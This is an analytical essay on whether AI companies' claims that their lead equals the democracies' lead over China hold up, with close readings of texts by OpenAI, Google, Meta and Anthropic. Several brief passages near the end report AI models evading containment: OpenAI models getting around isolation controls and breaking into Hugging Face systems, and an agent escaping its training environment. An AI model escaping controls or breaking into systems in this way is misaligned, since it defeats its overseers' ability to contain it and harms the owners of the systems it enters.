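# AI executives' argument that their company's lead is the democracies' lead over China, and how to judge it

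## The argument and the two ways of reading it

Since about 2024, the heads of the leading American AI companies have often argued that their companies must stay ahead because the United States, or the democracies together, must stay ahead of China. They make the argument in op-eds, essays, congressional testimony and submissions to government, usually to support or oppose a policy such as a safety law, a limit on chip sales or public money for data centres. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, set it out most fully in a 2024 op-ed, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*. Some people who have to weigh the argument take it as a real national security reason for going easy on AI companies at home, while others take it as a way for those companies to escape rules they would dislike with or without China.

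OpenAI made a typical version of the argument in March 2025, when the administration asked for comments on a national AI plan. It told the White House that a patchwork of AI laws "risks bogging down innovation and, in the case of AI, undermining America's leadership position". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes this line beside similar ones from Google and Anthropic. The line makes two claims without explaining how they are connected. The first is that the laws would slow the companies that build AI, including OpenAI, and the second is that the United States would lose its lead. Either could be true without the other. A law might badly hurt one company while its American rivals carried on, or it might slow every American company a little and still leave them all ahead of anyone in China.

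### Whose lead, and which rules

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available. A *company lead* is how far one developer is ahead of its nearest rival, usually stated in months. A *national lead* is how far the best developer in one country, or in the democracies together, is ahead of the best developer in China. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's "AI czar", was describing a national lead in June 2026 when he said the United States was six to nine months ahead and warned that it could lose that lead through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

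The two leads can change separately. Suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B, both are American, and B is five months ahead of the best developer in China. A's company lead is three months and the national lead is eight. If A closed, the national lead would fall only to five months, because B would then be the leading American developer. If B closed instead, the national lead would not change. If a law delayed both A and B by two months, A's company lead would still be three months, but the national lead would fall to six. This example leaves out whatever B or the Chinese developer gains by copying A. In the *merged argument*, a speaker treats the company lead and the national lead as the same thing and draws a policy conclusion from it.

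That conclusion often concerns a *domestic rule*, meaning a legal duty on AI developers at home, such as testing, published safety frameworks, incident reports or audits. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols for frontier models. It exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, an exemption that Anthropic supported. *Export controls* are government limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or models to other countries. *Preemption* is a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. Google asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models in its own 2025 submission, which Abiri also quotes. It matters who pays for each. Developers bear the cost of a domestic rule, and preemption relieves them of it. Export controls cost the chip sellers first, and may even help American developers by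 holding back their Chinese competitors.

### The argument before 2024

American alarm about losing to China in AI dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in the field by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article drawn from a longer study of the race narrative, relays the New Yorker's account of what Altman told US intelligence officials that year. He said that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Altman was seeking public money, not relief from regulation.

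The following year, Facebook used the rivalry with China to argue against regulation. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in April 2018, during a crisis set off by a data leak, an Associated Press photographer took a picture of his notes. Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018) quotes the answer he had prepared in case anyone asked about splitting up the company: "U.S. tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies." In the testimony itself, he told senators that if the law restricted American innovation in facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese ones.

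Other executives followed in 2019. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said that a breakup would only let Chinese companies fill the void. Days later Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google, complained of a Western "regulatory bias" that favoured China. Open Markets Institute's *Why Monopolies Abroad Don’t Justify Monopolies at Home* (2019) presented the two remarks together. David Marcus, who ran Facebook's cryptocurrency project, warned that without a good answer China would rebuild the financial system around a digital renminbi, and Brookings (2020) noted that this owed much to Zuckerberg's example. BuzzFeed News noted that Facebook had started to hold up China as a threat only as Washington's calls for regulation and antitrust action grew louder, and Zuckerberg had earlier worked hard to court Beijing. The timing is suggestive, but a company also has little reason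 to explain how regulation would help its competitors until someone proposes to regulate it.

The best early case for taking the rivalry seriously came from a public body with ties to the industry, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress had created the commission, and its fifteen members included technologists, security officials, executives and academics, with Schmidt as chair. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which opens the commission's 2021 final report, Schmidt and Work told Americans that they had to win the AI competition with China. Their reasons were AI-powered cyberattacks, military rivals adopting the technology, and China's use of it for surveillance and repression at home and increasingly abroad, none of which depended on any company's market share. They mainly wanted public spending, including $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35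 billion for American chip factories, since a single plant 110 miles across the water from China was making the vast majority of the most advanced chips. The commission also wanted tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

Schmidt and Work worried that only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to afford the biggest breakthroughs, a concern that someone arguing on those companies' behalf would not usually raise. But their remedy was a closer partnership between the government and American companies. VentureBeat reported that two commissioners, Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, abstained from two of the report's chapters over perceived conflicts of interest.

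Lobbyists meanwhile used the rivalry with China in debates that had little to do with defence. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, described how the rivalry had been used in arguments over antitrust, privacy and public funding. In September 2021 CCIA, a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a white paper arguing that a set of House antitrust bills endangered national security. One bill would have made leading American companies share data with other organisations, including foreign ones. Another would have restricted their mergers while leaving foreign rivals free to merge. Twelve former senior defence officials then signed a letter making a similar argument, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that big technology companies funded or had links with. A year later a vice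 president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the AI race with China in arguing against a federal privacy bill.

AI Now disputed the factual basis of the lobbyists' argument, which depended on Chinese competitors being free of regulation. At the time, Beijing was stepping up antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent and adding data-protection laws. Those laws may be weakly enforced, as the analysts AI Now cites acknowledge, but Chinese companies were not unregulated.

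In *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech*, the law professor Sitaraman (2020) disputes the inference from a company's lead to its country's lead. His main example, borrowed from the legal scholar Tim Wu, is the computer industry of the 1980s. Japan protected its national champions, NEC, Panasonic and Toshiba, while the United States pursued an antitrust case against IBM for more than a decade. The case made IBM cautious, which left room for Microsoft, Lotus and Apple, and the United States gained ground even though IBM lost it. One comparison between two countries cannot settle much, and a new software company in 1980 did not need the computing power that a frontier AI developer needs now. Sitaraman anticipated the objection about cost and answered it with public research funding, which may or may not be enough. But the example shows that a government can hurt its leading company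 without hurting the national lead, so anyone who equates the two has to explain why AI is different.

### Support or shield

On the *support reading*, national security gives a real additional reason against a domestic rule. If AI matters to military power and surveillance, then it matters which governments have the best AI. Anthropic argued in 2026 that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the norms that govern the technology. If the lead is also as short as Sacks described, a delay of a few months matters. A legislator who weighed only a safety law's compliance costs against the accidents it would prevent would then be leaving out a relevant consideration, whether or not any company had mentioned China. The worry also has sources outside the companies. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed the academic and policy literature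 and found that the framing comes largely from state actors and policy commentators who treat AI as a security matter.

If this reading fits a speaker, that speaker should favour rules that protect the national lead, such as a duty to guard models against theft or a limit on chip sales, even when those rules reduce their own company's sales or slow its work. The speaker should also want to know how much of the lead a proposed rule would take away, since losing a week of an eight-month lead is much less serious than losing half of it.

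On the *shield reading*, companies invoke national security mainly to protect themselves from rules they would oppose anyway. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* argues that the technology industry uses the race with China as "a shield against regulation", though it describes the motives as mixed. It cites the more than $85 million that Meta, Facebook's parent company, spent on a campaign whose advertisements described AI regulation as pro-Chinese. Abiri calls the underlying belief the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country should give up safety oversight to win, and thinks it survives because it suits companies and politicians. The best evidence for this reading is the history above, in which executives and lobbyists brought up China to oppose a breakup, limits on facial recognition, scrutiny of a cryptocurrency and a privacy bill.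 Those measures have little in common except that technology companies disliked them, so it is unlikely that competition with China was a good reason to oppose them all.

If the argument is a shield against regulation, executives should bring up China whenever a rule, large or small, threatens their company, and stop mentioning it when a rule is needed for security. Their silence is more informative, because a sincere hawk would also mention China when a law would slow American developers.

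By the summer of 2026, the prediction of silence looked wrong for at least some speakers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all said in writing that the frontier needed regulation. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that at the end of July Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Zuckerberg argued instead for spreading powerful AI widely. In September, President Trump rejected a coordinated slowdown that the heads of leading laboratories supported, citing American dominance over China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) adds that Trump and his allies dismissed the laboratories' safety concerns as overblown or self-serving.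 Here the government used the race with China as an argument against companies that were asking it to slow them down.

Asking for a rule is easy, however, if the rule barely burdens the speaker's company or hurts a competitor more. The Next Web describes Anthropic's preference for scarce chips and a few accountable laboratories as both a safety argument and a competitive one. It also sees self-interest in OpenAI's wish to spread American models abroad. A developer that sells no chips loses no chip sales by backing export controls, while Nvidia, which does sell them, opposes the controls. Neither position reveals much about how the speaker would choose if security and the company's interest conflicted, so cases where they do conflict are more useful evidence.

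None of this requires anyone to be lying. Transformer grants that some advocates of the race are true believers, and Responsible Statecraft says that the desire for profit and for American military strength often run together in the same people. Sitaraman cites the maxim that what is good for General Motors is good for America, and observes that people who present a company's case as neutral principle may not see whose interest it serves. An executive who believes that AI will decide the course of the century, and that no other company can be trusted to build it, has good reason to see the company's lead and the country's lead as the same thing. That belief can be sincere even if the argument built on it serves mainly to keep a regulator away. The argument can also be sound even if the person making it is cynical.

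A simple way to start examining the argument's role in a text is to remove China and see what is left of the request. Without China, Schmidt and Work's case for spending $35 billion on American chip factories loses most of its force, because the danger to that one plant was the main reason for the money. Facebook, however, would have opposed a breakup just as firmly if Zuckerberg's notes had left China out. That supports the shield reading of the notes, but it doesn't show that Zuckerberg was wrong about what a breakup would do for Chinese companies. Showing that would take evidence about breakups.

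## Finding whose lead a text defends: OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft

Taking China out of a text shows which of its requests depend on China. It doesn't show whose lead the author is defending, and authors seldom spell that out. They write "we" and "our lead", and the words can cover a company in one paragraph and a group of allied countries in the next. A reader can sort this out with a pencil in three steps:

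1. Mark every "we", "us" and "our", and every "lead", "leadership" or "ahead". Beside each, write whom the author means: the company, the American AI industry, the United States, or the democracies together.
2. Find the places where the answer changes, and check whether the author gives a reason for the change.
3. List what the author asks the government to do and the reason for each request, and note whose lead that reason concerns.

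Where "our" is ambiguous, it helps to replace it with each possible owner. If the sentence works equally well with "OpenAI's" and "America's", the author has merged the company with the country there. The industry needs its own label because a rule that slows every American developer does shorten the national lead. An author who argues from the whole industry therefore has less left to prove than one who argues from a single company.

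### Altman's op-ed of July 2024

Altman published his op-ed in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, quotes its main passages. Altman called control of AI the "urgent question of our time." He wrote that either the United States and its allies build AI that spreads the benefits and opens access, or authoritarian states and movements use AI to entrench and extend their power, and that there is "no third option." He cited Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever wins in AI will rule the world, and China's plan to lead by 2030. He warned that authoritarian governments, if they took the lead, could force companies to hand over user data and could build new cyberweapons.

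The first step of the reading gives this:

| Words in the op-ed | Whom Altman means |
|---|---|
| "nations or movements that don't share our values" | The United States and its allies |
| "The United States currently has a lead in AI development" | The country |
| "catch up and ultimately overtake us" | The country, though "us" would also fit its AI companies |
| "democratic AI has a lead over authoritarian AI" | Whoever builds "democratic AI" |
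| "the nations and technologists who have a lead" | Governments and AI developers together |

Altman first describes the lead as the country's, then, in the line about democratic AI, as belonging to a type of product, and finally as something nations and technologists share. He attributes the lead to the American political system, which left companies, entrepreneurs and academics free to research and build. That plausibly explains why the leading developers were American, but it shows only that the country's lead came from its companies, not that the country needs any particular one of them to stay in front. Altman doesn't claim a lead for OpenAI itself in any of these lines.

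The claim that there is no third option is weaker than it looks, because Altman's two futures differ both in which countries lead and in whether the leader shares the technology. That makes four combinations, and he mentions two. Democracies could lead while a few companies or agencies kept the best systems to themselves. An authoritarian country could also lead and give its models away, and by March 2025 OpenAI itself was complaining that the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were both state-controlled and free to use. A narrower version of the claim holds up better. If American developers fell far enough behind, a Chinese one would probably take the lead, since no other country had a serious contender. But this version doesn't address openness or how a democracy should govern its own developers.

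Altman asked for strong security measures to keep the coalition of democracies in the lead, and for far more infrastructure, from data centres to power plants. He also wanted a "commercial diplomacy policy" covering export controls and foreign investment, and new models for setting worldwide norms. He pointed to ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names, as an example for those models.

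The security request best fits a defense of the national lead. Suppose a Chinese developer stole the best model of developer A, which is three months ahead of its American rival B and eight months ahead of anyone in China. The theft would erase the national lead but leave A three months ahead of B, so someone who cared only about A's position among American companies would have less reason to worry about it. Infrastructure would help every American developer, and OpenAI would be among those helped most because it needs a great deal of computing power. The export policy could serve either lead, depending on what it restricted. A global norms body is hard to reconcile with a two-sided contest, because global norms would need some acceptance from the other side.

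None of the four requests is for relief from a domestic rule. GZERO Media, in *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, nevertheless detected an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Altman's explanation of the lead gives that interpretation some support, since readers who credit the lead to companies' freedom to build will probably be wary of limiting that freedom. OpenAI also opposed California's safety bill SB 1047 the following month, so leaving domestic rules off the list doesn't mean the company was content with them. Judged by its requests alone, though, the op-ed is mostly a case for public spending and foreign policy. In an interview about the op-ed for Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), Altman said that the democratic world needed "to win here" and complained that governments, including state governments, lacked urgency.

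### OpenAI's requests of March 2025

By the next spring OpenAI wanted the states to make fewer AI laws. Chris Lehane, its vice president for global affairs, signed its submission on the administration's AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025) wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said of America that "our lead is not wide and is narrowing". His evidence was R1, a model DeepSeek had just released, which he judged at best equal to several American models.

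Lehane explicitly defends the national lead here and doesn't discuss OpenAI's own lead over Google or Anthropic. He usually writes about "American AI companies" or "American AI labs", so he merges the industry with the country. Sometimes he uses a pronoun that could refer to either. He wanted Washington to keep foreign copyright law from binding American firms and "slowing our rate of progress", where "our" could mean the firms or the nation.

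Lehane credits China with four strategic advantages. Two are about China itself, an authoritarian state that can marshal money, data and energy quickly and can push its AI on countries that need its infrastructure funds. The other two are about law in democracies, where American states are proposing more AI bills and copyright law doesn't clearly protect AI training. OpenAI was asking Washington to change both of these at home. Elsewhere Lehane wrote that people's "freedom of intelligence" needed protection from both autocratic powers and "layers of laws and bureaucracy".

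Lehane presented preemption and voluntary partnership as a trade. Companies could work with the Commerce Department through a single "front door" on a "purely voluntary and optional" basis. The government would learn about new capabilities and risks, test models on secure premises and share classified intelligence about threats such as Chinese espionage. In return, participating companies would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane gave SB 1047 as an example of such a rule.

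His reason was that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. This difference is real, and it affects the national lead because a burden on every American developer and no Chinese one narrows the gap. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) presented the same view, describing preemption as fundamentally a debate about national security, economic dominance and federalism.

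The reason is still a poor fit for the request. Lehane complained of 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year, but a bill places little burden on a developer until it becomes law, and he didn't estimate how many weeks or months compliance would take. The specific protection he wanted covered only state rules on frontier model security, a much smaller group that includes rules a security hawk might welcome. The objection to a patchwork is also an objection to having many different rules. One binding federal standard would answer it as well as the voluntary scheme Lehane asked for, and developers would still have an enforceable duty to the public.

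**Copyright.** American law allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, under a doctrine called fair use, and OpenAI wanted the government to help ensure that AI training qualified. Lehane called this "a matter of national security". He argued that Chinese developers would use whatever data they liked, and that if American companies had no fair use access, "the race for AI is effectively over". This argument does concern the national lead, since losing fair use would hurt all American developers. But Lehane treats losing fair use as losing the data, when developers could still buy licences. Licensing everything a frontier model trains on might be slow and very expensive, and some owners would refuse. To show that the race would be over, Lehane would need to estimate how far this would set American developers back.

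He also asked the government to monitor copyright litigation and step in where "pro-innovation principles" were at risk, which would help companies that were defending lawsuits at the time. According to Just Security, the News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, sent comments to the same consultation. Publishers would bear much of the cost of a broad fair use rule. *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) presents the copyright and preemption requests as two uses of one argument.

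**Infrastructure.** Lehane wrote that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting for AI projects and would flow to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party if the United States moved too slowly. He proposed government loans, tax credits and purchase guarantees, and a law to speed up the building of power lines, which can take ten years or more. He also proposed special zones where AI power projects could skip some environmental review, perhaps through a national security waiver. His prediction is doubtful, since many of those investors would have trouble putting money into Chinese state-backed projects. A better argument for his proposals is that training frontier models takes enormous amounts of electricity, and more of it would help whichever American developer was in front.

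The export section of the submission uses "lead" in yet another sense, in which the country leads when its companies have the most customers. Lehane wanted to keep advanced chips and American AI from China while "winning diffusion" everywhere else, and he set out this plan using two terms from investors' presentations. The "total addressable market" was the whole world minus China and its few allies, and the "serviceable addressable market" was the countries willing to build on American systems. He also wanted federal agencies to approve AI tools faster, and one possible criterion was that the vendor have its own model in the top twenty of a recognised ranking. That would exclude a small company that built on someone else's model, but OpenAI would meet it easily.

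According to Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan*, OpenAI wanted looser laws and more investment, with the joint goals of American leadership and thwarting China. That October, in another submission to the White House, OpenAI (2025) tied the country's lead to four national resources: chips, data, talent and energy. It did not include relief from state safety laws among them, although it welcomed a federal move to streamline state-by-state processes for building energy infrastructure.

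### Google's principles and the Senate hearing

Google used the democracies' lead to explain a change to its AI principles. On 4 February 2025 it removed a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue". The passage had ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm, including weapons, according to screenshots described in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025). Google also dropped a pledge against some uses in surveillance, according to Fortune (2025). When reporters asked about the change, a spokesperson referred them to a blog post by Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president.

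That post, Google's *Responsible AI*, doesn't mention the removed pledge. Hassabis and Manyika describe a global competition for AI leadership and write, "We believe democracies should lead in AI development". The next sentence adds companies as partners of governments that share democratic values. Then they introduce the new principles "with that backdrop". The pronouns are easy to mark because "we" means Google throughout, and the lead belongs to the democracies. The third step turns up nothing because Google doesn't ask the government to change the law. Google uses the national lead here as the reason for dropping a rule it had set for itself.

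Hassabis gave a fuller explanation ten days later in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that capable models had become widely available and that "Western democratic values are under threat", so Google was "duty bound" to help where it could. His examples were defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks, and he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons. This is a serious argument for working with democratic governments, and it explains some change in the principles, but it doesn't explain removing the whole passage. Someone with those views could have added an exception for defensive work and kept the rest of the pledge.

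Google's March 2025 submission on the Action Plan overlapped a good deal with OpenAI's. Besides preemption, Google asked for copyright exceptions that would let developers train on publicly available material. It also objected that recent export rules put too much of a burden on American cloud providers, which include Google.

Altman repeated the either-or argument from his op-ed in later appearances before Congress, as The Next Web noted. On 8 May 2025 he and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race. Altman said it was hard to see how OpenAI could comply with fifty sets of state rules, and he favoured a single, light federal framework. Smith argued that the race between the United States and China would depend above all on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. He accepted security conditions on chip exports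 but wanted to drop caps on how many chips many countries could buy.

Smith's measure, adoption abroad, is different from a lead in capability. A country can be months ahead in capability even if nobody abroad buys its models, and a country with slightly worse models could win on adoption by making them cheap. Adoption is a reasonable security concern, because a government that runs its hospitals and ministries on Chinese systems may come to depend on China. But measuring the lead by adoption makes Microsoft's foreign sales part of the national lead by definition. It removes the need to explain why a company's lead is also the country's, which Altman's op-ed at least tried to do, and it makes almost any rule that reduces an American company's exports look like a loss for the United States.

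### Zuckerberg's two-month advantage

Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Zuckerberg published on 10 August 2026, merges the company's lead with the democracies' lead most explicitly. It mainly argues that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, should go to everyone and not to a few institutions. Most of the essay is about a contest between companies. Zuckerberg writes that other laboratories build AI for businesses and governments, so institutions will gain power over individuals "if those labs lead", while individuals will gain if Meta's "beliefs and principles lead". Both sides of that contest are largely American, and China plays no part in it.

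In a section on American leadership, Zuckerberg shifts from the country to Meta. He starts with which nations will lead and says that the leading systems must "encode our values, grow our economy, and advance national security", where "our" means America's. He then says that the best way to achieve this is "to distribute our systems widely", where "our" could mean America's or Meta's, and that Meta will help by delivering its models to billions of people.

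Two sentences later he argues from a company's lead to a country's. He writes that AI is probably the most competitive industry in history and that rivals copy innovations within months. Because customers want the most advanced model, he says, "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He concludes that the margin of leadership is short, so the United States must speed up its own innovation and slow its geopolitical rivals. But the two months are how long a developer can charge for having the best model before another developer, quite possibly an American one, catches up. They don't measure the gap between the best American and the best Chinese developer, which Sacks had put at six to nine months that June.

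The difference matters because Zuckerberg uses the two-month lead to argue that any policy that slows American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at significant risk. One month is half of a two-month lead, but only between a ninth and a sixth of the lead that Sacks described. The loss might still be worth worrying about, but a legislator who took the two-month figure from the essay would think it several times more serious than one who used the national estimate.

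Zuckerberg does say that if American laboratories extend their lead by more than a few months, taking more time over new risks may lead to safer solutions. His opposition to delay therefore depends on the size of the lead, which someone could in principle measure. He also writes that falling behind in AI overall would "almost certainly" be a worse national security problem than any specific issue that arises in developing it, which is harder to test. Even if that is true, a legislator is choosing between a somewhat higher chance of falling behind and a somewhat higher chance of a specific harm, and a small enough increase in the chance of falling behind can be worth accepting.

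His requests point in different directions:

- He wants faster construction of power plants and data centres, and he wants to keep export controls on chips, which he says have slowed foreign laboratories. Both would help the national lead.
- In place of a fixed review period before release, he wants developers to give the government early access. They would share checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model taken partway through training, and lend technical staff to help secure critical systems. This would cost Meta something, and it would give the government a real security benefit without holding back the product.
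- He wants the law to protect distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and he opposes restrictions on the use of foreign open models.

The last request is hard to reconcile with a concern for the national lead. Distillation lets a follower catch up cheaply, whether the follower is Meta or a company in Beijing. Zuckerberg answers that American open models can't compete while their makers face limits on training data that foreign laboratories escape. That could justify letting American developers distil from one another, but a general right to learn from anything observable would also let Chinese developers learn from the leading American models.

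He also doesn't apply his main principle to foreign policy. Elsewhere in the essay he argues that safety comes from a balance of power, with many people, companies and AI systems checking each other, but between nations he wants one side ahead. He could defend the exception by arguing that an authoritarian state isn't just another competitor, and many readers would agree. They might then wonder whether a balance among American companies could survive a policy of never slowing any of them down. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) observed that he compared AI to earlier disruptive inventions when AI systems were already escaping the closed environments developers test them in.

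### Altman and Brockman's limits on superintelligence

During 2026 Altman moved away from the position of his op-ed. According to Axios, he was trying that summer to support both spreading AI and slowing it. OpenAI backed investment in open AI, while Altman talked with the White House about building the tools for *pacing*, deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In September he told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). China and Russia, which Altman had cited two years earlier as examples of the danger, are permanent members of that council.

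OpenAI's requests also changed. In March 2025 it wanted a voluntary scheme, but by October 2026, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it wanted governments to require frontier developers, and the companies that host and use their models, to secure their systems. One reason was an incident during OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, in which its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

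On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* they consider AI development through three "lenses", commercial, national and human. They say that competition between companies gives people choice and prevents a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems. But they start from the human lens, and their core belief is that people must stay in control. The national lead is now one consideration among several, whereas in 2024 the whole argument was built around it.

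Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes limits that could loosen as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew. A laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as a common measure of how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a tester takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that came next, averages these logarithms, reverses the sign and raises *e* to the result. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be set as a minimum perplexity.

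A ceiling affects a lead differently from a delay. Take developers A and B again, with A three months ahead of B and eight months ahead of the best developer in China, and suppose that all three advance at the same speed. If A reaches the threshold and stops, B catches up after three months and the Chinese developer after eight. If the limit applies only to the Americans, the Chinese developer then passes them. If it applies to everyone, all three wait at the same level until one of them can show adequate safeguards. In both cases the national lead, which Altman wanted to keep in 2024, shrinks while A waits, but the country can use it for up to eight months of safety work at the threshold before anyone in China arrives.

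Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they think every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. This is the biggest departure from the 2024 op-ed, which presented a choice between AI built by democracies and AI built by authoritarian governments. Altman now considers a third option, in which nobody builds the most powerful systems, and he prefers it to a future in which a democracy builds them and loses control.

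Part of the older position survives. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which set out OpenAI's ideas for international standards in September, has a section headed "The United States should lead". That recalls the op-ed's fourth request, for worldwide norms. Altman and Brockman also now write openly about the company's own lead, and they present the threat to it as coming from rival companies rather than China. They argue that shared rules are necessary so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind, and they say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from its training environment.

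The proposal lacks the details needed to judge how much of the national lead it would give up. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not. A limit far above current models would leave the American lead intact for years, while one close to them would start to reduce it at once and would be much harder to defend in Washington unless someone could also check what Chinese developers were doing.

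## How Anthropic uses the democracies' lead, for chip controls and for rules

Anthropic also holds that democracies must stay ahead of China in AI, but it has drawn different conclusions from this than OpenAI did in 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, first used the democracies' lead to argue for keeping advanced chips out of China. He also asked for light domestic rules in 2025 and much heavier ones by the middle of 2026. During 2026 he combined the two requests into one argument, that the lead gives democracies time they can use to work on safety.

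### Chips first

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the good that AI might do, Amodei proposed an *entente strategy*. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Once ahead, it would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its aims. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would gain less by holding out. The lead in this plan belongs to the coalition, and Amodei didn't propose using any of it to slow development.

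Three months later DeepSeek released R1, which matched recent American reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Many people took this as a sign that chip controls had failed, but Amodei argued the opposite in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He thought DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the industry's steady fall in costs, and that developers spend such savings on training better models, so they need as many chips as before. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would take millions of chips. If China could get that many, he argued, both countries would have such AI. Otherwise only the United States and its allies would, and they might make a temporary lead last by using AI to help build better AI.

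Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company, DeepSeek, now could too. He said that whether DeepSeek stayed there depended on how many chips it could get. His count helps in judging Anthropic's later texts, because a country with several frontier developers doesn't lose its lead when one of them falls behind.

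In its February 2025 statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic said that democracies had to lead in AI and that authoritarian countries must not use it to dominate the world militarily. It also mentioned serious risks that would need managing. The next month, in its response to the same White House consultation that OpenAI and Google answered, it asked for tighter chip controls, government testing of models for national security risks, better security at AI laboratories and much more electricity. It didn't ask Washington to override state laws.

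In June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Some of the ban's supporters argued, as OpenAI had in March, that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the country against China. Amodei opposed the ban in a New York Times op-ed. He sympathised with the worry about China and said he had backed stronger export controls because of it. But he thought ten years was far too long for a technology changing so fast, and Congress was offering no federal rule to replace the state ones. He wanted a federal law requiring the developers of the most powerful models to publish how they tested them and handled the risks. He was willing to let such a law supersede state laws once it existed.

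OpenAI and Amodei agreed that the national lead was valuable and at risk. OpenAI wanted to protect it by easing rules on American developers, and Amodei by restricting Chinese ones. In December, Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that, of the factors Washington could control, access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most likely to let China close the gap. If that is right, legislators worried about the lead could protect it more effectively by restricting that access than by dropping a transparency law.

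### A buffer to spend

Amodei connected chip controls to safety in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He argued that democracies couldn't stop AI development or slow it substantially, because authoritarian states would carry on. But he thought that denying autocracies chips for a few years would let democracies slow down modestly, build powerful AI more carefully and still finish first. Industry standards and regulation would then address the race among companies at home. On this argument, chip controls would help democracies regulate their own companies without losing the lead.

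*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critical response to the essay, argues that the same dangers are a reason to end the contest. In its view, if AI is as dangerous as its makers believe, competition between great powers is reckless, and only international cooperation can make AI safe. Amodei's buffer partly answers this objection, since a country that is comfortably ahead has less reason to cut corners. But the buffer doesn't restrain the country behind, which has more reason to cut corners once its rival has denied it chips.

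Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two futures. In one, Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and curbed distillation by Chinese companies, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington has done neither, and Chinese developers are only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to pass safety rules for fear of falling behind. On this view, legislators should worry about the short lead first, because it makes safety rules look too risky.

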